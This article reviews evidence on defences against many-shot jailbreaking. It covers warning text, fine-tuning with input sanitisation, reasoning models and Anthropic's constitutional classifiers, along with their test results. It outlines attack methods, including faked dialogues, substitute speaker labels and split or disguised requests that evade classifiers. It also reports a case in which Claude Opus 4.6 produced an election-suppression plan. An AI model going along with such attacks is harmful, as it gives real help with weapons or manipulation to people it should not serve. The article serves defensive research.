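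Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier* therefore credited the drop to a new layer that would classify and modify the prompt before the model read it. *LLM Guardrails Fall to a Simple "Many-Shot Jailbreaking" Attack, Anthropic Warns*, on the technology site Hackster, linked the drop to the same two steps and added that Claude already used them, along with fine-tuning to recognise the attack. Maginative's article correctly credited the warning instead.

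The paper reports the 61% and 2% figures for the warning text, which the team added to every test prompt without screening the prompts first. The team used a classifier only to score Claude's answers afterwards, and reported no result for a classifier as a defence.

Live Science's error is understandable, because the blog post's wording is easy to misread. A warning modifies the prompt, and Anthropic may well have planned to use a classifier to decide which prompts should receive one. The post compares its methods to a system that identified questions about elections and added context to them, which would fit that design. But if the classifier misses an attack, the model doesn't receive the warning, and the 2% figure doesn't include that kind of failure.

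The Hackster article also went beyond what Anthropic had said by listing fine-tuning among the measures in use. Anthropic had not said in detail what it had deployed, and its blog post describes fine-tuning as a method the researchers had tried and found insufficient.

### What the team left untested

The biggest gap in the evidence for the warning is that the paper doesn't measure how often it made Claude refuse harmless requests. A model that receives a caution with every prompt may start refusing a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's about poisons. Mosconi seems to have anticipated this, since his text reminds Claude that the question may be innocent. Anthropic rejected a shorter context window because of its drawbacks for users, so a developer can't choose sensibly between that and the warning without knowing the rate of wrongful refusals.

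The team also tested the warning only against attacks that took no account of it, although Anthropic said in its blog post that it was watching for variations that might evade detection. Real attackers adapt, and anyone can read the warning's fixed text in the paper. The low success rate of attacks in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how the warning would perform against attackers who know about it.

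The published results for the warning cover only Claude 2.0. Anthropic had already released the Claude 3 family when the blog post appeared, and said it was still studying how prompt-based defences affected the usefulness of those models.

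## Have the defences held up since 2024?

Anthropic's 2024 finding that fine-tuning leaves the exponent largely unchanged does not always hold. In April 2025 two researchers fine-tuned a small open model and flattened the slope that the exponent measures, though only for attacks no longer than the ones they had trained it on. Anthropic has since added classifiers that screen prompts and answers. These stop most jailbreaks in the areas they cover, but the main results don't separate many-shot attacks from other jailbreaks.

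### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery reported the new result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's 2024 paper.

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text in which special markers show who is speaking. It learns in training to treat the assistant's turns as its own behaviour and the user's turns as material that may be wrong or hostile. With input sanitisation, the company running the model removes these markers from whatever the user types, so an invented dialogue looks less like a real conversation history. Attackers can substitute their own labels, and Ackerman and Panickssery assumed they would.

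Their training set had about 4,000 examples. The attack prompts contained 8 to 65 shots for insults and 8 to 49 for harmful requests. Half used the standard markers and half used substitute labels. Every attack ended with the answer the model should have given, such as a refusal, and the researchers trained the model only on that final answer. They also mixed in ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities.

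They then ran 100 attacks from each of four test sets, two of which contained harmful requests from sources not used in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the share of appropriate answers at the longest attack length, which was 48 shots for most sets and 28 for the third. Where the judges differed, it gives both figures.

| Test set | Original model | Original model, markers removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, markers removed |
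|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Removing the markers stopped nearly all the harmful answers, even without fine-tuning. This probably overstates how well input sanitisation works. Ackerman and Panickssery suspected that the model was too small to follow a dialogue with unfamiliar labels, and that a larger one could. Sanitisation was also much less effective against insults, where fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement.

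The slope also improved, but not equally on every set. On the insults and two of the harmful sets, fine-tuning brought it to about zero or slightly above, so extra examples no longer made a bad answer more likely. On the first harmful set it stayed negative, going from −0.022 to −0.013 with substitute labels, so each added example still helped the attack, but by less.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the substitute labels in their training data for succeeding where Anthropic had not. They write that without these labels, the fine-tuned model doesn't generalise beyond its training set. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tested its model on longer attacks than it had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery's model coped with new kinds of harmful request, but they never tested it on attacks longer than those in its training. The two experiments also used different models, so comparing them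 can't show which change mattered.

The fine-tuning did little damage elsewhere. The model did as well as before on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within the range expected by chance. The model also refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The exception was long, ordinary conversations. Judges who compared the two models' replies side by side preferred the original model in 52–59% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 18–23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw its replies alone, they rated them just as appropriate as the original's, so the loss was mainly one of style. The researchers expected a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to reduce the loss, but didn't test this.

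The researchers also tried training the model to predict the harmful answers inside the invented dialogues, on the theory that it would learn to distinguish the fake assistant from itself. This flattened the slope very effectively, but they abandoned it as too dangerous because the model might have been learning the behaviour it was supposed to resist.

### Longer attacks and larger models

Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 shots because they took Llama 3.1's context window to be 8,192 tokens. That was the limit for the earlier Llama 3. Meta lists 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1.

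The mistake matters because it changes what a forecast in the paper implies. On the first harmful set, where the slope remained negative, the researchers expected the fine-tuned model to start failing again at about 256 shots. An attack of that length would take about 32,000 tokens. They described this as four times the model's context window, but it is actually about a quarter of the window. By their projection, the attack would therefore work again on the same model at a length well within its window.

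The forecast is rough because the slope is so shallow that a small error in it moves the predicted failure point a long way. In the paper's fitted lines, that point ranges from about 200 to 550 shots. The researchers argued that the slope was unlikely to worsen in longer attacks, because Anthropic had seen no such change in larger models at hundreds of shots. But Anthropic measured models without this training, so its results are weak evidence of how far the training's protection extends. Training on longer attacks might solve the problem, as the paper suggests, and a large developer could afford to try.

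Tests on an eight-billion-parameter model also can't show how the defence would work in a larger one. A larger model would probably recognise a dialogue with substitute labels more easily, and in the 2024 tests the larger Claude models tended to learn faster from harmful examples. But a larger model might also learn more from the protective training.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than three months after Anthropic's disclosure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's technical report, describes a mitigation that neutralised even 256-shot attacks. Yet at 48 shots the 8B model as released insulted the user in about 96 of 100 cases and gave inappropriate answers to nearly half of one set of harmful requests. Meta may have tested other behaviour, and insults may not have been a priority, but the failures on harmful requests are harder to reconcile with a general fix.

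### Added text and longer reasoning

Some researchers are still trying to stop the attack by adding text to the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes SafeEnd, which appends one fixed example of a refusal. This resembles a defence that barely helped in 2024, but it uses one refusal instead of twenty and puts it after the user's text, where it may have more influence. The test prompts averaged about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens including the example, while Anthropic's longest ran to nearly 70,000, so it is unclear whether one refusal can outweigh hundreds of harmful examples. Warning-style defences in general are unlikely to hold up against attackers who know the added text and design prompts to overcome it.

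Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, offer a different kind of protection. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether more reasoning made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. The attacks included many-shot jailbreaking, which the researchers had not trained the models to resist.

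In one set of tests, models had to solve maths problems while ignoring a marked passage. An attacker filled this passage with examples of the wrong answers it wanted, such as replying "42" to everything. Longer attacks worked better, as they had in 2024, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computing power for reasoning.

The results on harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the standard requests but up to 25% of the time on a reworded version, where more reasoning didn't seem to help. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, since it was often unclear whether an answer to a reworded request broke the rules. That is a fair point about the scoring, but it leaves the evidence for reasoning weakest on the requests most like those in Anthropic's original study and strongest on artificial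 tasks with one right answer.

Later work on attacks in general has qualified the benefit of extra reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can also benefit from it, but that it consistently makes a model less robust if the intermediate steps are exposed. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and training on attacked data increases the benefit. If that holds for many-shot attacks, reasoning would work better alongside fine-tuning like Ackerman and Panickssery's than as a replacement for it.

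### Screening by classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers, which leave the model unchanged. The team included Cem Anil, the first author of the many-shot paper, and Francesco Mosconi, who had developed the warning defence.

They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and what it should block. They used a language model to generate many example prompts and answers from the list, then fine-tuned two classifiers on them. One screens the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

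Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates. This makes sense because, for a classifier that checks only the answer, adding more invented dialogues to the prompt doesn't make a plainly harmful answer look harmless.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found one. Many-shot jailbreaking did not appear among the successful attacks. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because the participants chose their own methods and the paper doesn't report how many of them tried long many-shot prompts. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai,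 which made it unusable as a product.

An improved version was much more practical. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The team drew on the 2024 many-shot paper, among other sources, when building the attacks. But the two success rates combine every kind of attack, so they don't show how often many-shot prompts succeeded.

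Filters from other developers have caused more false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama Guard 3, which Meta released with its Llama 3 models, reduced rule-breaking answers in English by 86% when it screened both prompts and answers, but roughly doubled the rate of false refusals.

Attackers could get past Anthropic's own system by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

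They then cut the cost by screening in two stages, so that a cheap first check passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity while it writes. Since the model has already done that computation, the probe costs almost nothing. The team compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production queries refused |
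|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage screening with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last figure rests on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, testers would expect to find about four, and they would find one or none by chance roughly one time in nine.

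Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The evidence on many-shot jailbreaking has two gaps. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with other classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they cut the prompts off at 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length Anthropic had reached in 2024. The classifiers in both papers also cover only weapons, while most of the 2024 tests concerned other behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and insults.

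### The position in late 2026

Developers' current safety reports don't always cover many-shot jailbreaking separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has headings for single harmful requests, multi-turn conversations and the robustness of its safeguards, but none for many-shot jailbreaking or an update to the 2024 success rates. Its long-context heading is under capabilities, not safety. The general robustness tests may include many-shot prompts. According to the card, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

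Models can also fail in long conversations that are entirely real. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) describes a test by the publication Transformer in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The conversation ran to nearly 50,000 words over several days, about as long as the largest prompts in Anthropic's 2024 study. The attack was different, however, because the tester led Claude to the plan gradually and Claude wrote its own side of the exchange. The result shows that long conversations remain a weak point, but not whether invented dialogues would jailbreak Opus 4.6.

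Anthropic has acknowledged that its filters need more work. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development to make it safer. He wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop quoted the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

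Amodei said the reason was the overall standard of the filters, not any one attack. This is consistent with the good results from January, which came from a system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about weapons. As models become more capable, a filter that lets through the same small share of attacks allows more serious harm.
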